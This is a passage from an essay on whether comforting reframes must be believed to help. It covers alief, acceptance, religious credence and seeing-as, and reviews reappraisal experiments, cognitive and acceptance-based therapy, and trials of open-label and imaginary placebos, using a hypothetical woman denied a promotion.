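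Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Against Alief* that Gendler has not discovered a new kind of mental state. Ordinary beliefs also come with feelings and a readiness to act. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed will be frightened and prepare to run. If the content of an alief can be true or false, as a belief's can, Mandelbaum sees nothing to set aliefs apart from states that psychologists already recognise. If that content is only a string of associations, he thinks aliefs cannot explain Gendler's cases.

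He illustrates the second problem with an experiment by Paul Rozin that Gendler uses. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then decided for themselves which to label "sucrose" and which "sodium cyanide". The experimenter mixed the contents of each bottle with water in a separate glass. Participants were more reluctant to drink from the glass prepared from the bottle labelled cyanide. They could not have picked out that glass from a bare association between cyanide and danger, so they must have connected the danger with that glass in particular, and this connection seems to be propositional.

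Mandelbaum's dilemma threatens Gendler's classification more than it threatens her examples. However their state should be classified, the drinkers hesitated over what they knew was sugar water, which shows that a chosen label can affect someone who doesn't believe it.

### Frames that people live by

The attitudes discussed so far are mostly brief or confined to one task, but some people live by a frame for years. Van Leeuwen thinks that much of what people call religious belief is a separate attitude, which he calls *religious credence*, though he does not mean a degree of belief. He contrasts it with factual belief, such as the belief that dogs have noses. Factual beliefs guide people wherever they are relevant, supply the background for their other thinking, and tend to change in response to contrary evidence. Religious credences generally do none of this. People treat them as bearing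 on how they ought to live, elaborate on them freely, and revise them when they lose faith in a special authority.

Van Leeuwen quotes the anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris, who describe something like this among the Vezo of Madagascar. When Vezo build tombs, interpret dreams or try to explain an illness, they take their dead ancestors to exist and have power. In other contexts they represent death as total annihilation. Van Leeuwen also cites Sauvayre's research on people who left cults, which found that a conflict of values, such as a member deciding that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

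Religious credence can be about things other than religion. Van Leeuwen imagines a student who misreads a history book and concludes that Mao's policies did not cause famine. The student has a factual belief, but a committed Maoist could hold the same claim as a religious credence. A recovering drinker might have this attitude to her support group's account of addiction, if she regards it as part of who she is and defers to older members on what it means.

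Neil Levy disputes the evidence for a separate attitude, arguing in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* that people apply other beliefs just as inconsistently. In a summary of his view, Levy (2017) points out that even people who studied evolution at college often draw conclusions that do not fit it. He attributes this to *processing fluency*, how easily the mind handles a proposition, which depends partly on how hard the proposition is to imagine. In *Two paradigms for religious representation*, Van Leeuwen (2017) replies that Levy misrepresents what Van Leeuwen meant by factual belief, and that Levy's theory conflicts with much of the cognitive science of religion.

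Levy has since put more weight on other explanations. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, Levy says that people often take a claim on trust and learn little more than the sentence itself, so they believe it but don't know how to act on it. Because they trust their source, they may also reasonably ignore evidence that seems to count against the claim. Sometimes people don't believe what they report. Levy describes a study by Schaffner and Luks, who showed people photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's first inauguration and at Barack Obama's, and asked which photograph showed more people. A substantial minority of Trump voters picked the Trump photograph. Levy thinks it very implausible that they saw a bigger crowd there, and takes them to have been showing support for Trump.

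The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Levy (2024), in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, claims that the content explains many of the odd cases but "far from all". A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, finds it plausible that some people's religious attitudes do match his description. So the attitude probably exists, but acting on a claim only some of the time is weak evidence of it. If the woman never asked whether her colleagues got promotions that year, she may not believe the budget explanation, or she may have picked up the sentence from her colleague without thinking about what else would follow from it.

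### Seeing something differently

A person can also take up a frame without adopting any new claim. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a drawing that people can see as either a duck's head or a rabbit's. The lines stay the same, and someone who switches from the duck to the rabbit has not changed her mind about them. Wittgenstein remarks that seeing an aspect, like imagining, is subject to the will. It makes sense to tell someone to see the figure *this* way now, but not to see a leaf as green.

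This fits the mentor's reframe well. The woman already knows that her reviewer praised two projects and criticised the third, and she tries to see the same review as praise with a reservation. Trying does not guarantee success, as Camp observes about characterizations, but she can try just because it would help, which she could not do with a belief.

The review differs from the drawing in one way. No fact settles whether the drawing is really a duck, but the reviewer had an opinion of the woman's work and either recommended her or did not. Seeing the review as praise is harmless if she is only deciding what to dwell on. But if it leads her to assume that the reviewer recommended her, she has gone from seeing an aspect to holding a belief that could be false.

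### Compartments and leaks

Rationalists, a loose community of people who discuss how to reason better, many of them on the forum LessWrong, have their own versions of these ideas. The community's wiki has an entry on alief, and several well-known posts are about what to do with claims that seem useful but false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Belief in Belief" (2007) discusses Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. Visitors offer to listen for its breathing, but he says it is inaudible. They suggest throwing flour to reveal its outline, and he replies that flour passes through it. Yudkowsky points out that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so he must expect what someone with no dragon would expect. He may believe only that it is good to believe in the dragon, which Daniel Dennett calls *belief in belief*. The woman would be in a similar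 position if she told everyone it was the budget but always had a reason not to ring her friend in finance.

Valentine's "In Praise of Fake Frameworks" (2017) recommends using false frames knowingly, whereas the man with the dragon doesn't realise what he is doing. Valentine defines fake frameworks as ways of seeing the world that are probably or obviously wrong in some important respect, and thinks being able to use them is a valuable skill. His view is close to Vaihinger's, and it seems to need only acceptance or make-believe, provided the user remembers that the framework is fake.

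Nate Soares goes further in "Dark Arts of Rationality" (2014). One of his techniques is to compartmentalise on purpose. He keeps a motivating falsehood, such as the idea that nothing is beyond his grasp, for the part of his life where it helps, and an accurate view for everything else. The "Dark Arts" of the title are techniques like this, which rationalists usually warn each other against.

A common objection is that compartments leak. Suppose that the woman tries Soares's technique at work. On Monday, convinced that nothing is beyond her, she promises a report by Friday, and by Thursday she is missing dinner with her sister to finish it. She made the promise inside the compartment but pays for it outside. Memory causes another kind of leak, because a year later she may recall being sure of her abilities and forget that the confidence was meant only for the office. (Whether practice does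 turn into belief in this way is a question for experiments.)

She also needs to notice when to leave the compartment. The children in the Playdough experiment could do this because they believed throughout that it was Playdough. If the woman still believes that some things are beyond her, and this belief can stop her from making a rash promise, then even at work she is accepting or imagining that nothing is beyond her, not fully believing it. If she loses the accurate belief while she is working, nothing will warn her that she is overreaching. A defender of Soares might answer that belief comes in degrees, as Schwitzgebel holds, and that a little of the false belief is enough to motivate her. That seems possible, but a weaker belief would presumably motivate her less.

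### Matching the attitudes to the reframes

No single attitude suits all four reframes. Acceptance best fits the budget explanation, because the woman can use that explanation as a premise at work while thinking it unlikely. Seeing-as suits the mentor's reframe, and useful fiction suits the novel. Her sister's reframe is harder to place, because it offers her a goal. When she plans her week, she could accept that her evenings come first, whether or not she feels that they do. If guarding her evenings became part of who she was, her attitude might come to resemble religious credence, although her sister has little special authority. An alief could accompany any of the four if a phrase or object came to trigger the response she wanted.

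The table compares the attitudes on the four tests of belief.

| Attitude | Holds across situations? | Feeds inference and bets? | Yields to counter-evidence? | Would she sincerely assert it to a stranger? | Reframe it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | No, only in its context | Inference in that context, but not bets | Only if using it stops paying off | No, unless she also believes it | The budget cut, and the free evenings as a goal to plan around |
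| Useful fiction | No, only while she is using it | Inference within the fiction, but not bets | No, she already thinks it false | No | The middle chapter of a novel |
| Alief | Wherever the cue appears | Hardly, it prompts action directly | No | No, she may well assert the opposite | None by itself, but it can accompany any |
| Religious credence | Mostly in its own settings | To some extent in those settings | Rarely, though it may not survive a loss of trust in an authority | Often, as a commitment | The free evenings, if they become part of who she is |
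| Seeing-as | No, it comes and goes | Only by guiding what she notices | Not directly, since it makes no claim | She would say "I see it that way" | The two praised projects |

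## Must a reframe be believed to change how someone feels?

The woman can write a civil email on the assumption that money was the obstacle, whether or not she believes it. It is less clear whether the assumption will ease her hurt. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on reappraisal but have rarely asked participants whether they believed what they told themselves, so most of the evidence about belief is indirect.

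### What happens in a reappraisal experiment

In a typical experiment, a participant looks at unpleasant photographs. On some trials she looks and reacts naturally. On others, the experimenter asks her to think about the picture in a way that makes it less upsetting. In an example from The Conversation's *You can change your emotions*, she sees a frail man in a hospital bed and tells herself that he is getting good treatment and will be better soon. After a few seconds she rates how she feels, and the researchers compare her ratings on the two kinds of trial. Some researchers also record her heart rate, sweating or brain activity. She never finds out what happened to the man, and the researchers usually don't ask how likely she thinks it is that he recovered.

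The meta-analysis "Dealing with Feeling" (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. It expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Reinterpreting the upsetting event had an effect of 0.36, compared with 0.45 for taking another perspective on it, such as a detached observer's, and 0.27 for distraction. If feelings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.36 means the average person who reinterprets an event feels better than about 64% of those who do not.

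The figure for the detached view matters because people can take that view without accepting any new claim. Someone can look at the man in the bed as a doctor might and still think that he is dying. If this helps them about as much as telling themselves that he will recover, then believing a more cheerful story can't be the only way that reappraisal helps.

The comparison between the two techniques is shaky, though, because Webb and colleagues mostly compared results from different experiments. Direct comparisons have given conflicting results. In *Social good reappraisal as a novel and effective emotion regulation strategy*, distancing lowered negative feeling more than thinking about the good one could do by facing the situation. But *The Role of Cognitive Control in Older Adult Cognitive Reappraisal* found a larger drop in unpleasant feeling when older adults looked for a positive meaning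 than when they took a detached view. The argument depends only on both techniques helping, which they did in both experiments.

A later and much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in a study with 21,644 participants, Wang, Goldenberg and colleagues (2021) taught two brief reappraisal techniques, reconstrual and repurposing, to people in 87 countries. Both techniques improved people's feelings by similar amounts, and neither made people less willing to take precautions against the virus. If participants had felt better because they now thought the virus was less dangerous, some of them would probably have planned fewer precautions. They seem to have felt better while still taking the threat seriously, although the researchers measured intentions, not behaviour.

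### Thinking of a reframe and dwelling on it

When the colleague mentions the budget, the woman has a new explanation available, but she may not do anything with it. *What Parts of Reappraisal Make Us Feel Better?* (Waugh, Vlasenko and McRae, 2022) separates *generating* reappraisals, which means coming up with other ways to read a situation, from *implementing* one, which means choosing it and elaborating on it. For example, someone might tell himself that the pandemic gave him more time with his family, and then remember the fun they had.

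In the first experiment, 89 students looked at negative pictures for five seconds each. On some trials they thought only of positive explanations for what they saw, and on others of both positive and negative ones. They rated how positive they felt from 1 to 5. Then they saw the same picture for another five seconds and dwelt on one of their explanations, choosing a positive one to feel better or a negative one to feel worse.

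| What the students did | Rating after first viewing | Rating after second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at a neutral picture twice | 2.96 | 2.97 |
| Looked at a negative picture twice | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| Thought of positive explanations, then dwelt on one | 2.50 | 3.06 |
| Thought of both kinds, then dwelt on a positive one | 2.18 | 2.97 |
| Thought of both kinds, then dwelt on a negative one | 2.22 | 1.49 |

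When students thought of both kinds of explanation, they felt only about 0.3 points better than when they just looked. Dwelling on a positive explanation then added 0.8 points, which brought them up to the level of a neutral picture. The *d* of 1.79 for this second step compares people with themselves, so it cannot be compared with the 0.36 from the meta-analysis. The pattern recurred in a second experiment with new students.

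Waugh and colleagues conclude that the largest emotional changes come from implementing a reappraisal. That conclusion rests mainly on the mixed trials, in which students thought of both kinds of explanation. When students thought only of positive explanations, their ratings were already 0.6 points higher after the first viewing, and dwelling on one explanation added slightly less than that. Waugh and colleagues had included the mixed trials because they anticipated that students with only positive explanations to think of might start dwelling on one early.

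The last two rows of the table are the most informative about belief. In both, students had just thought of good and bad explanations for the same picture, and they felt about the same. Ten seconds later, their ratings differed by 1.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on which explanation the experimenters had asked them to dwell on. They had learned nothing new about the picture in between. If their feelings followed their beliefs, the students must have believed a happy or an unhappy story on request, trial after trial, and there are good reasons to doubt that people can do that. More likely, they directed their attention and imagination, and their feelings followed.

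One weakness of this argument is that Waugh and colleagues describe implementing a reappraisal as partly an attempt to believe it, but did not ask whether the attempts succeeded. A story about a stranger in a photograph is also unusually easy to believe, because no later event will contradict it and nothing in the participant's life depends on it. By contrast, the woman's reframe has to account for a curt email and an awkward silence in the lift, and she will see the same managers on Monday.

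Generating explanations also had an effect, though a smaller one. Waugh and colleagues suggest that merely thinking of alternatives may weaken a person's first, negative reading. This could happen even if she finds each alternative unlikely. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.8 that her managers think poorly of her. Then her colleague suggests that the budget was the reason. She gives that explanation a credence of only 0.2, but because she had not thought about money before, her credence in the managers' low opinion drops to 0.6. If a low opinion would hurt her at 10 and any other reason at 2, her expected hurt falls from 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. She has some reason to feel better because her beliefs have changed, even though she does not believe her colleague's explanation.

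### Could participants just be following instructions?

If an experimenter asks people to make themselves feel better and then asks how good they feel, they can guess what answer is expected. Some participants may report an improvement to be helpful, or because they think the rating tests how well they did the task.

Waugh and colleagues' results are some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Participants saw both instructions at the start of each trial, so they knew while generating explanations whether they would later try to feel better or worse. Yet their ratings at that stage were almost the same, at 2.18 and 2.22. Forgetting what was coming doesn't explain this, because students in the second experiment who rated how positive they *expected* to feel in the next few seconds gave lower ratings when they were about to dwell on a negative explanation. So people were not simply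 reporting whichever feeling the trial was leading up to. But a participant eager to comply could still have waited for the second viewing and then given the answer that the instruction called for.

Measures that people cannot easily fake have given mixed results. In *Positive and Detached Reappraisal of Threatening Music in Younger and Older Adults*, younger adults who reappraised menacing music reported that it was less arousing and more pleasant, but the researchers found no effect on any behavioural or physiological measure. By contrast, the older adults in *The Role of Cognitive Control in Older Adult Cognitive Reappraisal* had slower heart rates and weaker skin responses when they took a detached view of unpleasant pictures, and their heart rates correlated modestly with their ratings (*r* = 0.35). Zaehringer and colleagues pooled 78 studies of this kind in "Psychophysiological Effects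 of Downregulating Negative Emotions" (2020). They found small and inconsistent effects on measures such as heart rate and sweating, but larger and more consistent effects on the muscle that furrows the brow and on how strongly people startle at a sudden noise.

Changes in brain activity do not always match changes in what people report feeling. Many researchers have treated lower activity in the amygdala, a region that responds to threats and other things that matter to a person, as a sign that reappraisal is working. But *Cognitive strategies to regulate emotions*, a review, describes an experiment by McRae and colleagues in which distraction reduced amygdala activity more than reappraisal did, while reappraisal reduced reported negative feeling more.

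In *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026) tested the link on a far larger scale, with 40 brain-imaging datasets and 2,175 participants. People whose ratings improved more under reappraisal tended to show a bigger drop in amygdala activity, but the correlation was only 0.08, so each measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Questionnaires about how often people reappraise in daily life had no detectable relation to either measure. In the four largest samples (730 people in total), unpleasant pictures raised amygdala activity a little, and reappraisal left it unchanged (*d* = 0.01). A statistical model that estimates negative feeling from activity across the whole brain gave slightly higher readings during reappraisal than during plain viewing.

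The participants may really have felt better. The correlation of 0.08 concerns differences between people, so it could be tiny even if almost everyone felt some relief. The amygdala also responds to pleasant and merely striking things, and Sicorello and colleagues suggest that reappraisal may change the quality of an emotion without making its object matter less. The woman could go from feeling humiliated to feeling determined and still care a great deal about the promotion.

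None of these measures detects belief. People's hearts race at films they know are fiction. A slower pulse would be good evidence that a reframe had calmed the woman, but she might still not think the budget was to blame.

### Feeling good and seeming true

If a reframe works only when it is believable, people should favour plausible ones when deciding which to pursue. Luo, McRae and Waugh (2025) tested this in *Committing to emotion regulation*, in three experiments with 52, 58 and 134 participants. After generating a reappraisal, participants could choose whether to implement it. The researchers compared two possible influences on this choice: how positive participants felt after generating the reappraisal, and how plausible it was, meaning how far it reflected what might actually be happening or could happen.

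People's choices tracked how good they felt when the reappraisal was positive, but how plausible the reappraisal was when it was negative. The third experiment gave people a motive either to feel better or to understand the source of their stress, and in both cases they relied mainly on how they felt. One might have expected those with the second motive to care more about plausibility.

People therefore seem to hold gloomy explanations to a stricter standard of evidence than cheerful ones, at least when they can choose which to pursue. Plausibility may still matter, though. People may discard the least believable ideas before putting them into words, which would leave little difference in plausibility among the rest. And Luo and colleagues studied what makes people continue with a reappraisal, which may differ from what makes it help. Waugh writes in The Conversation that participants in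 the experiment with 52 students chose to continue only about half the time when the alternative was to distract themselves.

In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Alternatiivsete tõlgenduste sisu, hulga ja usutavuse seosed ümberhindamise edukusega*, Heinvere (2022) looked at whether reframes help more when they are plausible. She knew of no earlier study that had asked participants to judge the plausibility of their own reframes. Her 254 participants read two short scenes, wrote down their first interpretation and rated their feelings. They then had a minute to write as many other interpretations as they could, to make themselves feel less bad, and rated their feelings again. On average they wrote only about two per scene, but their positive feelings rose and their negative feelings fell by about one point each on a seven-point scale.

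Participants also rated how sure they would be, in that situation, that each interpretation matched reality, and predicted how choosing to think that way would change their feelings. They expected to feel more positive when an interpretation seemed more plausible than their first one. But a gain in plausibility did not predict how much more positive they actually felt after the exercise. A better predictor was whether the new interpretations made the situation fit their goals.

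The result for negative feelings was less clear. More plausible interpretations went with a slightly larger drop, but the relation just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). Heinvere compared people's actual change in mood with the average plausibility of everything they wrote, and an average can't show whether someone took comfort from a single convincing idea or from a funny one. Her results make a large effect of plausibility unlikely in this kind of exercise, but a modest one is still quite possible.

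People may therefore be wrong about why reframes help. They expect believable reframes to cheer them up more, but then feel better for other reasons.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Role of Creativity in the Effectiveness of Cognitive Reappraisal*, found that a reframe can even seem to benefit from being far-fetched. They collected 946 reinterpretations of unpleasant pictures from 75 people who considered themselves creative. For a picture of vomit, one person suggested that a woman who longed for a baby had just found out she was pregnant. Another suggested that a girl had poured leftovers into the toilet so that she could ask the boy she liked to fix it. Then 45 other people rated how novel each idea was, how well it fitted the picture and how much better it could make them feel. Novelty and fit both predicted how helpful people thought an idea was, novelty more strongly.

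A reappraisal can easily fit a picture without being likely. The story about the girl and the leftovers fits well enough, though hardly anyone would think it likely to be true. The ratings may also reflect which ideas people enjoyed more than which ones changed their mood. In an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, 30 students invented their own reappraisals, and the ones they rated as more creative were also the ones they rated as more effective (*r* = 0.44). When graduate students trained in psychology judged the creativity of the same reappraisals, their judgments had almost no relation to the reported effectiveness (*r* = 0.07). The students who invented the reappraisals may have given the ones they liked high ratings for both creativity and effectiveness.

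### When disbelief gets in the way

But many people have repeated something sensible to themselves and felt no better. Shigematsu and Kobayashi (2022), in *Relationship between emotion regulation strategies and total conviction in promoting behavior change*, describe this as "I understand the theory, but it does not make sense to me." They think that reappraisal works when people reach *total conviction*, which often comes with a sudden realisation and a physical feeling such as refreshment. In their example, an employee who has made a mistake may know in theory that she can learn from it, but she stays miserable until the thought convinces her.

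The experimenters tested the idea on 42 students in Japan. Each student held a hand in water at 9°C for as long as possible. The experimenters then showed them a fake newspaper article claiming that putting one's hands in cold water helps to prevent juvenile dementia. The students rated how useful they thought it was, then put a hand in the water again. On average, they lasted 83 seconds the first time and 88 seconds the second.

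Students who reported more conviction tended to increase their time more (β = 0.299). Conviction accounted for about 9% of the variation in these changes, and the relation narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Shigematsu and Kobayashi still treat it as support for their view, partly because an earlier Japanese experiment by Ito had found longer times among convinced participants.

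The timing of the conviction question is a more serious problem than the *p*-value. The experimenters waited until after the second immersion and the debriefing to ask whether students had been truly convinced, hoping that a relaxed chat over tea would encourage honest answers. By then, the students knew how they had done and had to recall a state of mind that the debriefing may well have disturbed. A student who had just lasted an extra minute might reasonably infer that the article had convinced her. Performance could therefore have shaped the reports of conviction, instead of conviction improving performance as it does in the theory.

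The experiment also had no group that did the task twice without reading an article, and Shigematsu and Kobayashi say they would have wanted about 77 participants. A better test would give people more and less credible versions of the article and measure conviction before the second immersion. The experiment fits the idea that belief helps but is very weak evidence for it. It also measured how long people put up with pain, which may not depend on belief in the same way as how hurt they feel about a lost promotion.

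Another experiment suggests that repeating a statement one doesn't believe can do harm. In "Positive Self-Statements: Power for Some, Peril for Others" (2009), Wood, Perunovic and Lee had students write down their thoughts and feelings for four minutes. Some of them also repeated "I am a lovable person" each time they heard a bell. Among students with low self-esteem, those who repeated the sentence felt worse afterwards than those who did not. Students with high self-esteem felt a little better for repeating it.

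Wood and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the sentence and what people already think of themselves. Someone who doubts that she is lovable hears the sentence and thinks of reasons why it is false. In a further experiment, students with low self-esteem did better when they could consider how the sentence was and was not true of them than when they had to think only of how it was true. This fits the explanation, since people who are allowed to doubt the sentence do not also have to feel bad about doubting it.

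This could happen to the woman. If she repeats "my managers think highly of me" while giving it a credence of 0.2, each repetition may remind her of the curt email. The novel frame carries less of this risk because it contains no claim for her to rebut. Perhaps a frame that isn't believed backfires mainly when someone insists that it's true.

But Flynn and Bordieri (2020) failed to replicate the finding about self-statements, so it is unclear how often, if ever, they backfire. The original experiments sorted people by self-esteem, which is only a rough guide to whether someone believes a particular sentence. Low self-esteem could make a person react badly for other reasons, such as finding the exercise embarrassing.

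There is better evidence that reappraisal often fails. Ford and Troy (2019) argue in *Reappraisal Reconsidered* that people are frequently unable to do it successfully. Disbelief is one plausible reason, but so are the effort involved and the strength of the emotion.

### Two ways to treat a painful thought

Therapists have more reason than experimenters to ask people what they believe. In *cognitive therapy*, which Aaron Beck developed for depression, patients learn to examine the thoughts that accompany a low mood, commonly with a *thought record*. The woman might write down "The managers think I'm not good enough" and rate her belief in it at 80% and her sadness at 70%. She then lists evidence for and against the thought, writes a more balanced alternative and rates how much she believes it. Finally, she again rates her belief in the original thought and her sadness. If her belief has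 fallen to 50% and her sadness to 40%, the exercise has apparently gone well.

The method assumes that belief matters. A therapist who follows it would not encourage her to write "The budget was cut" if she thinks this is unlikely, and would probably suggest asking someone in finance. "I don't know why they refused me, and the reviewer liked two of my projects" is less comforting, but she could believe it straight away.

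It is harder to show that patients recover *because* their beliefs change. Depression makes gloomy thoughts seem more credible, so a patient whose mood lifts for any reason will probably believe them less. Researchers need to show that the change in thinking comes before the recovery, and that nothing else explains both. Most of them also use general questionnaires about negative thinking, which don't measure how strongly a patient believes a particular thought.

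Lorenzo-Luaces, German and DeRubeis concluded in their review "It's Complicated" (2015) that the techniques cognitive therapists use to change thinking do relieve depression, and that changes in thinking contribute to the improvement however patients arrive at them. The second conclusion is consistent with evidence that other treatments change thinking too. In a trial by Jacobson and colleagues (1996) with 150 depressed patients, a treatment that only helped people become more active worked about as well as full cognitive therapy and changed their negative thinking as much. Cristea and colleagues (2015) found in a meta-analysis that cognitive behavioural therapy reduced dysfunctional thinking more than control conditions did, but not clearly more than other psychotherapies.

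Later work gives some support to the view that lasting changes in thinking matter. Schmidt, Pfeifer and Strunk (2019) reported that patients' symptoms improved after shifts in their thinking during a session, and that shifts which lasted beyond the session helped to explain the link. This is a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign patients to have such shifts. Changes in belief probably explain part of why people recover in cognitive therapy, but disputing a thought is only one way to change a belief.

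In *acceptance and commitment therapy*, which Steven Hayes and colleagues developed, therapists teach *defusion*, a set of exercises that help people notice a thought as a thought, without having to obey or answer it. They do not usually argue about whether a painful thought is true. The woman might say "I'm having the thought that I'm not good enough" or sing the sentence to a silly tune. She doesn't need an alternative explanation, so she has no new claim to believe.

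In one exercise, people take a word that sums up a painful thought about themselves, such as "failure", and say it aloud rapidly until it sounds like noise. Masuda, Hayes and colleagues (2004) compared this with distraction and with trying to control the thought, in eight people who each tried more than one method. Repeating the word reduced their discomfort more than the other methods did. It also made the thought less believable to them, although nobody had given them evidence against it.

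Bach and Hayes (2002) found a similar pattern among hospital patients with psychotic symptoms, such as hearing voices. They randomly assigned 80 patients to usual treatment, either alone or with four sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy. Over the next four months, patients who had the extra sessions returned to hospital at half the rate of the others. They were *more* likely to report symptoms but found them less believable. Their improvement may have come from taking what the voices said less seriously, since it evidently did not depend on the voices going away.

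So a therapy that doesn't address whether a thought is true can still weaken the patient's belief in it, at least by the patient's own ratings. But these ratings may not measure credence. Someone who calls a thought less believable may mean that it no longer *feels* true when it comes to mind, a feeling Alston considers central to belief. She might still give the same odds if asked to bet. Repeating "failure" for half a minute taught the woman nothing about her managers, so if she is reasonable, her estimate of their opinion should not have changed. The thought may just upset her less.

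## Does a frame still work when it is openly offered as a choice or a fiction?

The colleague could try to convince the woman that the budget was cut, or he could admit, "I have no idea whether it was, but try thinking of it that way for a week." The second approach should fail if a frame helps only people who come to believe it, but it should work nearly as well as the first if a frame can help people who know it is a fiction or a choice. Reappraisal experiments can't settle this, because the experimenters seldom asked what participants believed. A more direct test is to tell people that a frame is a fiction or a choice before they use it. Researchers have done this with pills that contain no drug, imaginary pills, and courses on how to think about stress.

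### Pills that patients know to be inert

In an ordinary placebo trial, patients take a pill with no active drug but think it may be medicine, so any benefit could depend on a false belief. With an *open-label placebo*, they know the pill is inert. Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues drew attention to the idea in 2010 with a trial in people with irritable bowel syndrome. Others have since tried it for back pain, allergies, depression, cancer-related fatigue and exam nerves.

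*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 63 comparisons from 60 randomised trials, with 4,554 people in the analysis. People who took open-label placebos did better than controls by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.44). Webb and colleagues found an effect of about the same size for reinterpreting an upsetting event, though the trials were very different. Patients benefited more (0.47) from open-label placebos than healthy volunteers did (0.29).

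Estimates of how much open-label placebos help patients have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials* (von Wernsdorff, Loef and colleagues, 2021) combined only eleven trials and found an effect of 0.72. Fendel and colleagues suspect that researchers published the striking results first.

The effect also depends heavily on what researchers measure.

| Comparisons included | Number | Effect | 95% interval |
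|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported outcomes | 55 | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes (bodily measures or behaviour) | 17 | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Against no treatment | 41 | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Against a waiting list | 9 | 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| Against usual treatment | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Against the same pill or spray with a neutral explanation | 7 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.65 |

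The results in the first two rows may be biased because nobody in these trials was *blind*, meaning unaware of which treatment they had received. Someone who has just heard that placebos are powerful may rate her pain a point lower to be helpful, and someone who got nothing may be disappointed and rate hers higher. On the standard checklist for bias, this problem alone could put a trial in the worst category. Fendel and colleagues overrode that rating because otherwise every trial would have received it, and because knowing about the treatment is part of how an open-label placebo is supposed to work. Their reasoning is fair, but overriding the rating doesn't separate real relief from answers given to be helpful.

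The relief may be real even though the result for objective outcomes was weak. The interval includes a modest benefit, and 61 of the 66 objective measures came from trials in healthy people, who had less to gain. Placebos that patients believe are real medicine show a similar gap. An earlier meta-analysis that Fendel and colleagues cite put the effect of these placebos at 0.26 when patients rated themselves and 0.13 when observers rated them. So telling patients that the pill is a placebo may not explain the weaker objective results. Schaefer and Enge (2024), in *Open-label placebos enhance test performance and reduce anxiety in learner drivers*, even reported better driving-test performance among learners who took the pills for two weeks, but the study had only 68 participants.

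The last row of the table is more informative about belief. In those seven trials, the control group received the same pill or spray as the open-label placebo group, but with a technical explanation that gave them no reason to expect any benefit. The open-label group did better by 0.50. Swallowing or spraying something can't explain that difference, since both groups did it, so what the researchers told people apparently mattered.

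### What the usual script asks people to believe

Most of these trials use a script that Kaptchuk and colleagues developed. It makes four points: the placebo effect is powerful, the body responds to placebos automatically, a positive attitude is not necessary, and taking the pills faithfully is important. The script is honest about what the pill contains, but it also encourages patients to expect a benefit. A patient can believe, without contradiction, that her pill has no drug in it and that taking it will make her feel better.

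If the second belief produces the benefit, placebos should help less when researchers leave out the encouragement. The effect was 0.38 in the 55 comparisons with an encouraging script and 0.11 in the eight without one. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), and the interval for the eight, −0.25 to 0.46, includes both no effect and an effect as large as that of the full script. The data are therefore too weak to support Fendel and colleagues' conclusion that raising expectations is crucial.

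In an earlier analysis of healthy volunteers, *Open-label placebos*, Spille, Fendel and colleagues (2023) found that more suggestive instructions affected objective outcomes but had no clear influence on self-reports. We would expect the opposite if encouragement merely led people to give kinder ratings. But the analysis included very few objective results, so this finding could easily be due to chance.

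### Pretending to take a pill

In *Imaginary pills and open-label placebos can reduce test anxiety*, Buergler, Sezer and colleagues (2023) compared openly labelled placebo pills with imaginary ones. They randomly assigned 173 University of Basel students who reported test anxiety to three groups. One group took two pills a day for the three weeks before an exam, knowing they were inert. Another imagined taking two pills a day, and the control group did neither.

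Each student first had a video call with a researcher. Students in the imaginary-pill group described their problem and how they would like to feel, and heard about research on placebos and imagination. Then they designed their own pill, choosing its size, shape, colour and packaging, and practised taking it. The open-label group heard a version of the usual script. Students in the control group talked about their exam, their anxiety and how they studied, but got no advice.

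| Group | Students | Average length of call | Anxiety just before the exam (20 to 80) | Average grade (1 to 6, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary pill | 55 | 44 minutes | 44.7 | 4.94 |
| Open-label placebo | 59 | 29 minutes | 47.6 | 4.92 |
| Control | 59 | 20 minutes | 52.1 | 4.62 |

Buergler and colleagues found that the two pill groups together were less anxious than the control group after adjusting for students' initial anxiety (*d* = 0.71). The imaginary and real pills did not differ detectably (*d* = 0.11). The evidence on grades is less convincing, because only 120 students had a numerical grade and the three groups did not differ significantly overall, though the two pill groups combined did slightly better than controls (*p* = 0.050).

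It isn't clear whether the pills made anyone calmer, because the paper gives two different sets of starting scores. According to one, anxiety fell by four or five points in the pill groups and rose slightly in the control group. According to the other, it barely changed in the pill groups and rose by nearly five points in the control group as the exam approached. Either way, the pill groups did better than the control group by a similar margin, but they may only have avoided getting worse.

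Three of the students reported a dry mouth, goose bumps or warmth in the belly straight after "taking" the imaginary pill, effects that the researcher had suggested during the call. Presumably all the students knew the pill wasn't real and, like the children with the Playdough cookie, could go along with the pretence anyway.

But they may well have believed the exercise would help. Right after the call, students in both pill groups expected to be less anxious before the exam than controls did (*d* = 0.92). Students who expected less anxiety also reported less before the exam (*r* = 0.56). Part of that correlation probably reflects self-knowledge, because people who always panic before exams can predict they will panic again.

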